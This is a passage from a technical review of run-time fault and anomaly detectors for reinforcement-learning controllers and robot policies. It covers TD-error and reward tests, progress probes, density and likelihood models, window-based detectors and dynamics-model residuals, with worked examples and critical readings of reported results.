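Suppose a sensor freezes in the state with value 10, and the system computes its reward from the same frozen reading. Every later step then has a reward of 1 and a next value of 10, so the error stays at 0 however far the real system drifts. More generally, a frozen reading gives a constant error of r − (1 − γ)V(s). For a lander frozen at a value of 41, with a discount of 0.99 and no reward, the error is −0.41 per step, which is easy to miss among ordinary variation. A reward measured by an independent sensor could expose the drift, as could a check for readings that repeat exactly.

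A critic can also be badly wrong and still have small TD errors, because its successive estimates can be consistent with each other without being accurate. If γ = 0.99 and every estimate is 50 too high, V(s) rises by 50 and γV(s′) by 49.5, so each TD error shifts by only −0.5. *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* (2022) concludes that TD error is not an effective measure of a value function's accuracy, even on data from the policy itself.

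### Why a low value is a poor alarm

An alarm that triggers whenever the value estimate is low would be simpler, but it would also flag bad states that are familiar from training. If training included many steep, tilted descents that ended in crashes, the critic should assign them low values even though they are not abnormal.

Discounting also lowers the value at the start of any long task. Sa, Stulov and Bhageria (2026), in *ValueFormer*, built a critic for a two-armed robot that makes sandwiches. Their value labels start at about 0.23 for a typical successful run of 73 seconds and rise to 1 at the end. Even if the critic reproduced those labels exactly, a detector that flagged values below 0.3 would give a false alarm for the first 12 seconds of every such run. A detector can also miss abnormal inputs, because critics sometimes give high values to unfamiliar states, as they did to the impossible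 robot skills.

Deng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *UniIntervene*, call a low-value trigger unreliable because a robot arm routinely passes through low-value states while it makes contact, aligns a part or adjusts its grip. Their detector tracks the recent trend instead:

Rₜ = (1 − Vₜ) Σᵢ γᵣⁱ [ε − ΔVₜ₋ᵢ].

Here ε is the expected gain in value per step, ΔV is the actual gain, and γᵣ gives older steps less weight. With ε at 0.02, a robot whose value has risen to 0.4 in steps of 0.03 has no shortfall. A robot whose value stays at 0.6 falls short by 0.02 at every step, so it triggers the alarm first despite its higher value.

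On two tasks, the detector's F1 score for deciding when to intervene was 0.882 with the trend and 0.832 without it. These scores support using the trend, but they don't measure unsupervised detection after deployment, because Deng and colleagues use the detector while the policy is still learning and fit its value function to successful and failed runs.

### Systems that record no reward

The TD error requires a reward at every step, but many deployed systems don't log one. A simulator can compute the lander's reward from its exact position and velocity, but a real craft may have no instruments that measure them. Policies trained by imitation often never had a reward. The sandwich robot's policy learned from demonstrations, so Sa and colleagues had to train a critic separately.

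Some systems can compute a reward from signals they already receive. *DeepADMR* (Yahja, Kaviani and colleagues, 2023) uses such a reward to monitor a policy that routes data between moving radios with no fixed base stations. At each step, a radio sends a packet to one neighbour or broadcasts it, and the receivers return acknowledgements. The reward is positive for exactly one acknowledgement and negative for none or several, with a bonus when the packet reaches its destination. Each radio can therefore compute its own TD errors during operation.

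They trained the policy and critic with PPO in networks of 12 radios without interference. PPO usually combines temporal-difference (TD) errors over several steps, but they set it to use only one-step errors, which the detector would later monitor. They then recorded TD errors from normal operation.

For each new error, the detector measures the distance to its nearest neighbours among the recorded errors. It finds p, the share of normal distances that are at least as large, and computes log(α/p) for a chosen limit α. With α at 0.05, a p of 0.01 gives +1.6 and a p of 0.5 gives −2.3. The detector adds up these values with CUSUM, a standard method for detecting lasting changes, so the effect of an isolated outlier fades but a persistent shift raises an alarm. Normal errors don't have to average zero, and an unusually good step counts as much as an unusually bad one.

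Yahja and colleagues found persistent shifts in the TD error in two tests, one in which a jammer prevented the sending radio from receiving acknowledgements and one in which the network had 50 radios. They report the results only as curves of detections against false alarms, without AUROCs, error rates at a chosen threshold or detection delays. They also did not compare the TD error with the reward alone. A jammer that blocks acknowledgements lowers the reward directly, so counting the missing acknowledgements might have worked just as well. The alarm in the 50-radio test is hard to interpret because they say the routing policy copes properly with larger networks.

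Little work from 2025 or 2026 uses the TD error itself as a run-time alarm. Mittag and colleagues mention a reward residual in their lander benchmark, but only as one possible input to their CUSUM detector. An older monitor, *SMARLA* (2023), uses the controller's Q-values, but it feeds them to a model trained to predict safety violations, so it needs examples of violations.

### A test for falling rewards

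A detector doesn't need a critic if it has enough recorded rewards. *Detecting Rewards Deterioration in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg and Mannor, 2021) compares new rewards with those the same policy earned at the same points in earlier episodes.

Standard tests for a falling average assume independent samples, which rewards within an episode are not. In HalfCheetah, Greenberg and Mannor found correlations that lasted for hundreds of steps, and the variance also changed during the episode. They therefore treat the rewards of an episode as one vector X and estimate its covariance matrix Σ from reference episodes. Their main statistic is

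s(X) = 1ᵀ Σ⁻¹ X,

where 1 is a vector of ones. This is a weighted sum of the rewards, and a low result indicates deterioration. If the rewards are normally distributed and the fault lowers all of them equally, no other test with the same false-alarm rate detects the fault more often.

Suppose an episode has two uncorrelated rewards with variances of 100 and 1, and a fault lowers both by 1. The plain sum falls by 2, which is only 0.2 standard deviations, since its standard deviation is about 10. The weights in s(X) are 0.01 and 1, so the weighted sum falls by 1.01, or about one standard deviation. When rewards are correlated, a weight can be negative, because subtracting one reward helps cancel the noise it shares with another.

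The test runs 10 to 40 times per episode, so even a small false-alarm rate per test would add up. Greenberg and Mannor therefore set the threshold by simulation. They draw whole episodes at random from the reference data, which preserves the correlations within each episode, and join them into a long run. They apply every scheduled test to that run and keep the most extreme result. After many repetitions, they choose the threshold that only 5% of the simulated runs would cross.

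The resulting limit is a 5% chance of any false alarm in a run of 50 episodes of HalfCheetah, or 30 episodes of either of the other two tasks, a pendulum and a walking humanoid. The rates measured on new normal runs were close to 5%. The limit holds only if the reference episodes represent normal operation, and only for a run of that length. Over ten such runs, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 40%.

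Greenberg and Mannor then increased the penalty on control effort in all three tasks. Their tests detected every increase, usually within a few episodes. On the pendulum, a test of the plain average reward missed the change even when the penalty was tripled. These cases favour their tests, however, because the reward drops fairly evenly, as the tests assume. They also involve no machine failure, since a higher penalty changes the reward but not the motion of a fixed policy.

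Physical changes were sometimes harder to detect. Lengthening the pendulum's pole lowered some rewards but slightly raised the most heavily weighted ones, so the weighted-sum test failed. A combination of three tests, including one of the plain average, gave at least reasonable results on every change tested. The reference sets were large, at 3,000 to 10,000 episodes, although 300 were enough for reasonable results on HalfCheetah. The test can raise an alarm partway through an episode, but a small deterioration may take many episodes to detect, so the test suits gradual wear better than sudden failure.

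### Progress as a value estimate

If the reward on every step is known in advance, nobody has to log it. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π*0.6*, use such a reward to train robots that fold laundry, make espresso and assemble boxes. Each step costs 1 until the task succeeds, and a failure brings a large penalty. Without discounting, the value of a state on the way to success is then minus the number of steps left, and the TD error before the final step is

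δ = −1 + V(s′) − V(s).

If the estimate drops from 40 steps left to 39, the error is −1 − 39 + 40 = 0. If a shirt slips and the estimate jumps from 40 to 55, the error is −1 − 55 + 40 = −16. The reward of −1 per step also makes a frozen camera detectable, because an estimate stuck at 40 gives an error of −1 on every step.

Amin and colleagues show a value estimate falling when the robot makes a mistake. *PF-RL* (2026) shows one leveling off or falling after a failed grasp or a slip, then rising as the robot recovers. Both papers use the estimates to train policies, and their plots of selected runs do not show false-alarm or miss rates.

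### Progress read from a robot model's activations

A robot model trained by imitation has no critic, but its internal layers may still contain information about progress. In *Progress Probes P²*, Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) looked for this information in π0.5, a vision-language-action model that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot actions. They recorded the activations (the numbers that a layer computes) during successful demonstrations and fitted a linear regression to predict the fraction of the demonstration remaining, ζ = 1 − t/T, at step t of T.

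These labels are based on elapsed time in demonstrations known to have succeeded, so nobody has to annotate individual steps or collect failures. Elapsed time is a crude measure of progress, however, because a pause in a demonstration also counts as progress.

During operation, the anomaly score is the probe's estimate minus the fraction that should remain at that time:

zₜ = ζ̂ₜ − (1 − t/μ),

where μ is the average length of a successful demonstration. If μ is 200 steps, half the task should remain at step 100. A probe output of 0.7 gives a score of 0.2, meaning that the robot is behind schedule. Negative scores raise no alarm.

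This score is closely related to the TD error. Multiplying the probe's output by μ gives an estimated number of steps left, so V = −μζ̂ is a value estimate for a reward of −1 per step. If the output starts at 1, the TD errors up to step t add up to −μzₜ. In the example they total −100 − 140 + 200 = −40, which is −200 × 0.2. Unlike a full value function, the probe has learned only from successful runs, so it cannot assign a low value to a hopeless state and can only place that state somewhere along a successful run.

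### How well Progress Probes detected failures

In simulation, Bhardwaj and colleagues fitted the probe to 300 demonstrations of six tasks and tested it on 600 runs of the policy, half of them failures. The highest score in each run separated failed from successful runs with an AUROC of 0.909. For single steps, the AUROC was 0.788 when they counted every step after a hand-marked failure point as abnormal.

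At a 5% false-alarm rate, the detector had caught none of the failed episodes by a quarter of the way through, 19% by halfway, 54% by three-quarters and 64% by the end, so it missed 36%. In the failed episodes it caught, the first alarm came on average 60% of the way through. This average doesn't measure the delay between the start of a failure and the alarm.

Elapsed time may account for part of the AUROC for whole runs. The score rises with time whenever the estimate stalls, and a run that never succeeds can continue until the time limit. Bhardwaj and colleagues didn't compare the score with a plain timer, so it's unclear how much the activations add.

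Among detectors that had seen no failures, one that models the density of the same activations did better than the probe on single steps, at 0.888, and about as well on whole runs, at 0.904. On tasks left out of training, it dropped to 0.571 and 0.634, while the probe still scored 0.794 and 0.900. This steady performance on new tasks is the strongest evidence for the probe. The probe also takes only about 0.026 milliseconds per estimate, because the policy already computes the activations.

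Bhardwaj and colleagues also tested the probe on a real robot arm with 20 runs of each task, half of them failures. These are the AUROCs for single steps:

| Task | Trained on all six tasks | Task left out of training |
|---|---|---|
| Stacking blocks | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Putting a knife in a bowl | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Picking up one of two stacked utensils | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Moving an open candy bag | 0.92 | 0.94 |
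| Moving an open coffee bag | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| Pouring coffee beans | 0.26 | 0.84 |

They report an average of 0.78 for training on all tasks, though the mean of the six figures is 0.72. They suggest that spilled beans may be too small to change the activations much, which would explain an AUROC near 0.5. But an AUROC of 0.26 means that scores were usually lower after a failure than during normal operation. The rise to 0.84 when pouring was left out of training is just as hard to explain. With only ten failures per task, the figures for single tasks are probably unstable.

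### Critics trained on failed runs

Other recent monitors are supervised, because they learn a value estimate from both failures and successes. In *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks*, Francis-Meretzki, Mutti and colleagues (2026) prove that the predictor of success with the lowest squared error is the policy's value function when success earns 1 and everything else earns 0. They train their predictor with TD errors, moving each step's prediction towards the next one and only the last towards the actual outcome. At run time, the alarm depends on the predicted probability of failure rather than the TD error, and they set its threshold by conformal calibration on successful runs.

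With the robot model π0 in simulation, this training raised the AUROC of a recurrent detector from 0.800 to 0.887 on familiar tasks and from 0.650 to 0.829 on new ones, but the AUROC of a simpler detector without memory fell from 0.805 to 0.721 on new tasks. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues scored every run of a task only up to the length of the shortest run, so a detector that only tracked elapsed time would have had no advantage.

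The labels given to failed runs also affect the alarm. *What Frozen VLAs Already Know About Success* (2026) trains probes on a target that rises towards 1 during a success and is 0 throughout a failure. Sa and colleagues object to such labels because the start of a failed run may look normal, and the critic then learns to associate normal images with failure. Their labels follow the success curve up to the stage that went wrong, then decline gradually.

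A gradual decline in the value estimate is a weak warning sign, however. When the sandwich robot skipped the lettuce, the estimate barely changed. *Beyond Monotonic Progress* (2026) also finds that progress-based estimates respond weakly to local mistakes, and trains on retries to produce clearer drops. *RoboValue* (2026), a benchmark for value models, measures whether the largest drop in an estimate occurs when an error begins.

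Sa and colleagues gave the critic a second output that predicts mistakes directly. Training it on the moments when a human operator took control, as well as on hand-marked mistakes, raised its AUROC from 0.69 to 0.94. At a false-alarm rate of 5% per frame, it gave a sustained alert before 95% of the operator's takeovers, with a median lead of 2.4 seconds. Because the critic checks two frames per second, a 5% rate allows about seven false frames in a 73-second sandwich-making task. The lead is relative to the operator's reaction, and the predictions still came several seconds after the mistakes.

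## Density and distance models of normal observations

A detector can also compare each new observation with recordings of normal ones, without using the controller's value estimates. This requires no critic or reward, so the detector can run alongside a policy trained by imitation. It can work only if abnormal observations look different from normal ones, individually or in short sequences.

### Mahalanobis distance

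Mahalanobis distance measures how far an observation x lies from the normal mean μ, taking into account how the readings usually vary together:

z(x) = (x − μ)ᵀ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (x − μ).

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the normal data. Mittag and colleagues add the small term λI in their lander benchmark so that the matrix has an inverse even if some reading hardly varies.

Suppose the moon lander usually corrects its position, so that it moves left when it is to the right of the pad. Let x be its horizontal position and v its horizontal velocity, both in standard deviations from their means, with a correlation of −0.9. Without λ, the score is

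z = (x² + 1.8xv + v²) / 0.19.

A lander at x = 1.5 and v = −1.5 is to the right and moving left, and scores 2.4. At x = 1.5 and v = 1.5, it is moving further right, and scores 45. Each reading is ordinary on its own, since about 13% of normally distributed readings are at least 1.5 standard deviations from the mean. But the second combination is unusual, because only 1% of normal pairs would score above 9.2.

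This calculation assumes that normal data form a single elliptical cloud, but real lander data don't, because the leg sensors read either 0 or 1. If a leg touches the ground in half of the recordings, the mean of its sensor is 0.5. A faulty reading of 0.5 would then look average, even though it never occurs in normal operation.

### Kernel density estimates

Kernel density estimation avoids the single cloud. It places a small bump K of width h on each of n stored observations and adds them up:

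p̂(x) = (1 / nhᵈ) Σᵢ K((x − xᵢ) / h),  z(x) = −log(p̂(x) + ε),

where d is the number of readings. The constant ε prevents the logarithm of zero, but it also caps the score. With ε = 10⁻¹², no score can exceed 27.6, so a moderately strange observation and an absurd one may tie.

The method assumes that the recordings cover normal operation densely at the scale of h, which becomes unrealistic as the number of readings, d, grows. According to the textbook *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024), reaching accuracy ε′ in the worst case takes on the order of (1/ε′)^(1 + d/2r) samples, where r describes how smooth the true density is. With r = 2 and ε′ = 0.01, that is about 1,000 samples for two readings and a million for eight, leaving out constant factors. *Minimax density estimation for growing dimension* (2017) finds that d must grow slightly more slowly than log n, where n is the number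 of recordings, for the error to vanish, so doubling the number of readings requires roughly squaring the number of recordings. In simulations in *Adaptive greedy algorithm for moderately large dimensions in kernel conditional density estimation* (2021), 100,000 samples were too few for good estimates above five dimensions unless the data had simplifying structure.

A detector only needs a score that is higher for abnormal observations, not an accurate density. *Kernel Density Estimators in Large Dimensions* (2024) shows that when h is small, a few extreme terms dominate the sum. If the nearest stored observation dominates and K is Gaussian, the score is roughly D²/(2h²) plus a constant, where D is the distance to that observation. The detector then ranks observations by their distance to the nearest stored observation, which can work even where p̂ is badly wrong. But the score depends heavily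 on which observations happened to be stored. In the 2026 lander benchmark, a kernel density detector using eight readings and at most 15,000 stored steps did well on some faults.

### Autoencoder reconstruction error

An autoencoder is a network that compresses an observation into a short code, f(x), and then tries to rebuild the observation from it. The anomaly score is the reconstruction error,

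z(x) = ‖x − g(f(x))‖².

Designers train an autoencoder on normal data and assume it will reconstruct abnormal observations less accurately. In *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, Bouman and Heskes (2025) prove that this assumption can fail even for observations arbitrarily far from the training data.

The lander's position and velocity show how. The best linear autoencoder with a one-number code keeps only the direction in which the normal data vary most, which is the line v = −x. It rebuilds every point on that line exactly, however far out:

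| Position, velocity | Mahalanobis score | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5, −1.5 (normal) | 2.4 | 0 |
| 1.5, 1.5 (drifting away) | 45 | 4.5 |
| 10, −10 (far outside the normal range) | 105 | 0 |

Bouman and Heskes found the same behaviour in small non-linear networks trained on two-dimensional data and in networks trained on images. A smaller code does not always solve the problem, although one earlier explanation was that an autoencoder learns to copy any input when its code is too large. The code in this example is already as small as it can be, and Bouman and Heskes also report failures in trained networks with small codes.

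Another remedy is to add a score for the code's distance from normal codes. This would catch the point (10, −10), whose code is far from them. According to Bouman and Heskes, this doesn't always work in non-linear networks, because an anomaly's code may lie close to normal codes.

### Isolation forests

An isolation forest doesn't estimate a density. It builds many random trees, each from a sample of the normal data. At every branch, the program picks one reading at random and a random split value between that reading's minimum and maximum, and it continues until the points are separated. The usual score is

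z(x) = 2^(−h̄(x) / c(n)),

where h̄(x) is the average number of splits on the path that x follows, and c(n) is the average for a random tree of n points. For 256 points, c is about 10.2, so an observation isolated after four splits scores 0.76 and one that takes twelve scores 0.44.

This method assumes that a few cuts, each on a single reading, will separate an anomaly from the rest. It therefore works better for extreme readings than for unusual combinations of readings, such as those of the drifting lander. The cuts also all fall within the normal range, so a reading just above the normal maximum gets the same score as one a thousand times larger.

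### Generative models that prefer unfamiliar images

Camera images have too many dimensions for kernel estimates, so researchers turned to deep generative models. A normalizing flow, for example, is an invertible network f that maps normal data to a standard Gaussian distribution p_Z. Its log-likelihood for an input is

log p(x) = log p_Z(f(x)) + log |det ∂f/∂x|,

where the last term corrects for how much f stretches or compresses space around x. The anomaly score is −log p(x), on the assumption that unfamiliar inputs have a lower likelihood than normal ones.

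Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) found in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* that a flow can assign higher likelihood to unfamiliar images than to new images of the kind it was trained on. They trained a flow on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and tested it on SVHN, a collection of house numbers. The flow used 3.46 bits per dimension to encode new CIFAR-10 images but only 2.39 for the house numbers, and fewer bits mean a higher likelihood. Each image has 3,072 dimensions, so the house numbers took about 3,300 fewer bits per image on average. Kim and Yoon (2026) note in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* that the AUROC for this pair can fall below 0.10.

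Two other kinds of generative model, variational autoencoders and PixelCNNs, failed in the same way. Averaging the likelihoods of five flows hardly changed the result. However, a flow trained on house numbers did not assign higher likelihoods to the photographs than to house numbers.

Images of a single colour had the highest likelihood, at 0.59 bits per dimension. A covered camera lens produces a nearly uniform image, so a likelihood detector for a camera-based controller might score a blocked view as more normal than any real one.

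### Explanations of the likelihood failure

Nalisnick and colleagues attributed the higher likelihood of SVHN images to pixel variance. SVHN has roughly the same mean as CIFAR-10 but a smaller variance, so its images lie closer to the centre, where the density is higher. For flows with a constant stretching term, their approximation predicts that SVHN will receive the higher likelihood regardless of the trained weights. They could also raise an image's likelihood by making it greyer.

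A Gaussian example shows why the number of dimensions matters. Let normal data follow a standard Gaussian in d dimensions, and let unfamiliar data have the same mean but a variance of 0.8 in each dimension. Under the normal density, the average log-likelihood of the unfamiliar data is higher by 0.1d, while the log-likelihood of normal data has a standard deviation of √(d/2). With eight readings, the difference is 0.8 and the standard deviation is 2, so the two groups overlap heavily. With 3,072 pixel values, the difference is 307 and the standard deviation is 39, so nearly every unfamiliar input has a higher likelihood than the normal inputs.

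*Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) describes the favoured data as "simpler" than the training data. Kim and Yoon use an identity that makes this precise. For normal data P, unfamiliar data Q and a model P_θ,

E_P[log P_θ] − E_Q[log P_θ] = KL(Q‖P_θ) − KL(P‖P_θ) + H(Q) − H(P),

where H is entropy, a measure of how varied the data are, and KL measures how much two distributions differ. Better training can bring KL(P‖P_θ) down to zero, but the left side is still negative if the entropy of P exceeds that of Q by more than KL(Q‖P). Even a perfect density model can therefore prefer unfamiliar data.

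In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) point out that samples rarely come from the region of highest density. A standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions is densest at its centre, but its samples lie about 55 units away. They therefore propose rejecting inputs with unusually high likelihood as well as those with unusually low likelihood. This method detected several of the difficult image collections.

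*A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (Kamkari, Ross and colleagues, 2024) examines why a flow trained on photographs gives house numbers a high likelihood but never generates them. Probability is density times volume, so a very dense region can still contain almost no probability if it is thin enough. The paper's method estimates the number of directions in which the model's density extends around an input, and accepts the input only if both this number and the likelihood are high.

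The choice of p_Z also affects likelihood. In *Likelihood Assignment for Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Generative Models*, Kamoi and Kobayashi (2019) replaced the single Gaussian with a mixture, which lowered the likelihood of unfamiliar images in two standard dataset pairs, one of them CIFAR-10 and SVHN. These explanations are compatible, but none is generally accepted as complete, and *Resultant* (2024) calls the fundamental reasons unresolved.

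Kim and Yoon's own remedy adds noise to each image before computing its likelihood, and adds more noise to images that are less similar to stored normal images. A separate pretrained network measures the similarity. The method corrected the ranking, but it worked about as well when the flow received the noise without the image. Detection evidently depends mostly on the similarity score, so there is little reason to keep the flow.

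### Likelihoods with few readings

Many controllers receive a few numbers instead of images. In *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026) tested a simple flow on 47 tabular datasets, most with fewer than 100 columns. Its AUROC was below 0.5 on only one dataset and averaged 0.858, the highest mean of the 14 methods compared. Isolation forests averaged 0.801, and a detector based on principal components averaged 0.772.

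They attribute the difference to lower dimension and weaker correlation between columns. But low dimension alone isn't enough. When they reduced images to 30 components, the AUROC for a flow trained on CIFAR-100 (a dataset similar to CIFAR-10) and tested on house numbers rose from 0.08 to 0.35, still worse than chance.

The datasets also contain separate records, whereas a controller's readings follow one another in time. A sensor that freezes at its average value repeats the same reading at the centre of the normal range. Both a Gaussian likelihood and the Mahalanobis score, which comes from the same formula, would rate that reading as the most normal possible.

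### Why a delayed sensor feed looks normal

Suppose the lander's readings start to arrive k steps late. The observation at step t is then the true state from step t − k, and any detector that scores single observations computes

z(oₜ) = z(sₜ₋ₖ),

which is exactly the score it would have given k steps earlier without the delay. No threshold can help, because the detector produces the same scores as in a normal flight, only later. This holds for every method described so far, however well it models normal data.

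In deployment, late readings might make the controller overcorrect and reach unfamiliar states that a detector could flag. Mittag and colleagues exclude this effect by delaying the readings in stored flights by up to ten steps.

Scoring several observations together doesn't solve the problem either. Ten consecutive delayed readings are also ten consecutive readings from a normal flight, and only a window that includes the start of the delay contains a jump back in time. Mittag and colleagues' detector, which scores windows of readings, had an AUROC of only 0.533 on delays. A detector has to compare the readings with something that isn't delayed, such as the controller's recent actions. If the sensor timestamps each reading, comparing the timestamps with the current time is enough.

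Windows do help with a frozen sensor, because they show that its readings repeat exactly.

### DEXTER

DEXTER (Nasvytis and colleagues, 2024) scores windows of ten steps. For each state variable, it computes hundreds of statistics from the ten values, including the minimum, the number of peaks, autocorrelations and properties of the frequency spectrum. *DEEDEE* (Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues, 2025) gives the number as 794. A separate isolation forest scores the statistics of each variable, and DEXTER averages the scores.

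Nasvytis and colleagues designed it for disturbances that persist from step to step, like a smudge on a lens. They trained policies under random noise that was independent at each step, then made the noise correlated partway through an episode:

Yₜ = φYₜ₋₁ + εₜ.

In a second version, each noise value depended on the one two steps before. The size of the noise was meant to stay the same, so that the change could be detected only from the order of the values in time.

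On a stream of pure noise, the two versions of DEXTER had AUROCs of 0.89 and 0.83. At the target of 1% false alarms per episode, their average detection delays were 20 and 28 steps. A detector based on predicting the next state did no better than chance and had an average delay of 200 steps, which is the value recorded when a detector raises no alarm.

DEXTER's results varied more on real control tasks. Its AUROC was 0.81 to 0.93 when the correlated noise affected the readings of CartPole, the pole-balancing task, but only 0.60 to 0.63 for two-step correlation on Reacher, a simulated two-joint arm.

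Larger faults were often harder for DEXTER to detect. On CartPole, its AUROC fell from 0.72 for a small constant force to 0.56 for a large one, while the prediction-based detector's rose from 0.59 to 1.00. For the large force, DEXTER's average delay was 200 steps, compared with 1.1 for the prediction-based detector. Nasvytis and colleagues attribute this to the time DEXTER needs to fill a window.

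DEXTER cannot detect the drifting lander, because each forest receives only one variable and the lander's position and velocity are each normal on their own. Averaging the forests' scores also makes a fault in a single sensor harder to detect. If the score from one of eight forests rises from 0.45 to 0.75, the overall score rises by less than 0.04. Nasvytis and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test noise correlated across variables.

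### DEEDEE

Aljaafari and colleagues kept DEXTER's windows and forests but reduced the 794 statistics to two. One is the mean of the window. The other measures how similar the latest reading is to the earlier ones:

k = s · exp(−D/σ²),  D = Σᵢ (x_last − xᵢ)²,

where the sum runs over the nine earlier readings, and s and σ are constants that the designer chooses.

Averaged over the settings they report, the AUROCs are as follows:

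| Change | Settings | DEXTER | DEEDEE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlated noise in the readings | 12 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| Correlated noise in the dynamics | 12 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| Altered actions, body mass or forces | 20 | 0.79 | 0.76 |

Two of DEXTER's figures in the last row look like copying errors. For altered body mass on Reacher, Aljaafari and colleagues list 0.85 and 0.88, the same as for another robot, but Nasvytis and colleagues had reported 0.71 and 0.73. The original figures would lower DEXTER's average to 0.77, about the same as DEEDEE's. On severe faults, both can score far below a detector that predicts the dynamics. When strong noise disturbed Reacher's actions, DEEDEE scored 0.65, DEXTER 0.62 and the prediction-based detector 0.99.

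Training DEEDEE on 45 episodes of 100 steps took about 2.2 seconds, compared with 20 minutes for DEXTER. These times exclude the search for σ, for which Aljaafari and colleagues used another 100 episodes. If they chose σ by its AUROC, those episodes must have contained labelled anomalies, and DEEDEE would not be fully unsupervised.

Aljaafari and colleagues do not explain why two statistics that ignore autocorrelation can detect correlated noise, but a short calculation suggests an answer. When noise has a standard deviation of 1 and its values are independent, they mostly cancel within a window, so the mean of ten has a standard deviation of 0.32. With φ = 0.95, the values tend to stay on the same side of zero, which raises that figure to 0.92. They also stay close to one another, so the average of D falls from 18 to about 4. Both statistics therefore change a great deal, even though single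 readings are as variable as before.

Using both the mean and the similarity measure was usually better than using either alone. For altered actions, mass or forces on Reacher, the similarity measure alone scored only 0.50 to 0.55, so nearly all of DEEDEE's performance there came from the mean. DEEDEE would miss a fault that leaves the level and short-term variation of every reading unchanged, even if the readings no longer fit the controller's actions.

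## Prediction errors of learned dynamics models

A lander with a weak engine can respond wrongly to a command even when every reading is normal. Engineers can detect this with a dynamics model, a network that predicts the next state s′ from the present state s and the chosen action a. They train the model on recordings of normal operation. After deployment, the detector compares each prediction with the state that follows and scores the difference, called the residual. This method requires no critic or reward, and it can reveal a fault one step after it begins, while the lander is still in familiar states.

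### From a residual to a score

Consider only the moon lander's vertical velocity, with invented numbers. Gravity lowers it by 0.02 per step, and the main engine at full power raises it by 0.06, so the model predicts a change of +0.04 whenever the engine fires. Suppose that residuals in normal flight follow a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ = 0.01. The negative log-likelihood of a residual e is then

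z = ½ log(2πσ²) + e² / 2σ².

On a normal step, the velocity might change by +0.045, which gives a residual of 0.005 and a score of −3.69 + 0.125 = −3.56. If the engine has lost half its power, the velocity changes by only +0.01, so the residual is −0.03 and the score rises to −3.69 + 4.5 = 0.81. Scores can be negative because a probability density can exceed 1.

A residual r can be scored by its Gaussian negative log-likelihood, ln σ + r²/(2σ²) + ½ ln 2π, where σ is the standard deviation of normal residuals. The ln σ term matters when σ differs between states. In a gusty region where σ is 0.03, a residual of −0.03 scores only −2.09. A model that outputs its own σ for each state can therefore give ordinary gusts low scores. Engineers train such a model by minimising the same formula over the normal data, which penalises a σ that is too small through the squared-residual term and one that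 is too large through the ln σ term.

The model's input must be the action the controller commanded. If the input were the thrust the engine actually delivered, the model would predict +0.01, the residual would be zero, and the detector would miss the fault.

### PEDM

Haider, Roscher and colleagues built a detector called PEDM (probabilistic ensemble dynamics model) in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning Agents with Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (2023). They ran a trained policy for 50 normal episodes and used 45 of them to train five networks. Each network started from different weights and had its own training set, drawn at random with replacement from the recorded transitions. Given a state and action, each network outputs a mean and a variance for every component of the next state. The variance represents randomness in the system, while differences between the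 networks reflect a lack of data.

At each step, PEDM draws 200 possible next states from each network, 1,000 in all. It measures how far each sample lies from the observed next state and keeps the smallest distance:

z = min over samples k of (1/d) Σᵢ (ŝ′ₖᵢ − s′ᵢ)²,

where d is the number of state components. One accurate sample is therefore enough for a low score. Haider and colleagues also tried the maximum, median and mean distance, and the minimum worked best in all their test scenarios.

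The minimum distance to the samples ignores most ordinary randomness, whereas the mean distance would rise with every increase in wind. For example, if all 1,000 samples come from the same one-dimensional Gaussian, an observation two standard deviations from the mean almost certainly has a sample right next to it, so it scores nearly zero. An observation six standard deviations from the mean is typically about 2.8 standard deviations from the nearest sample.

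With enough samples, however, one of them would land near any observation, and even abnormal steps would score nearly zero. Haider and colleagues did not see this with 200 samples per network, a small number for tasks with up to 23 state components. A network that predicts a very large variance could cause the same problem, and training does not determine what variance it predicts in unfamiliar states.

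They also tried scoring the likelihood of the observed state directly. This did nearly as well on CartPole, which has five state components in their version, but worse on HalfCheetah, which has 23 (an AUROC of 0.84 instead of 0.93). They explain that in many dimensions even normal observations have very low likelihoods, so tiny prediction errors can change the ranking.

PEDM can also raise an alarm when the controller is still performing well. On CartPole, strong disturbances reduced the policy's reward by only about 2%, yet PEDM detected them with an AUROC of 0.96.

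### Disagreement between dynamics models

An ensemble of M dynamics models also provides a simpler score, the variance of its predictions:

z(s, a) = (1/M) Σₘ ‖ŝ′ₘ − s̄′‖²,

where s̄′ is the average prediction. The observed next state does not appear in this formula. As with disagreement among critics, a weak engine can therefore raise the score only later, if it brings the craft into unfamiliar states. Mittag and colleagues write in their lander benchmark that models often disagree more under shifted dynamics, but this can happen only by that indirect route.

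Haider and colleagues compared the two scores using the same networks, on strong disturbances such as altered body mass, altered actions and external forces. These are the AUROCs:

| Score | CartPole | HalfCheetah | Pusher | Reacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of the samples | 0.49 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Smallest distance to the observed state | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.89 |

They suspect that the networks often make similar, overconfident mistakes in abnormal states. But when an engine loses power, all five networks can correctly predict what a healthy engine would do, so the abnormal outcome doesn't imply a mistake in what they learned.

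One advantage of disagreement is that a detector can compute it before the robot acts, while a residual is available only afterwards. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) uses disagreement to keep a robot away from unfamiliar situations. Training several copies of a large model would take too much computing power, so the paper adds an ensemble of small networks that predict the large model's internal state. The whole computation takes under 0.1 seconds on an ordinary desktop computer.

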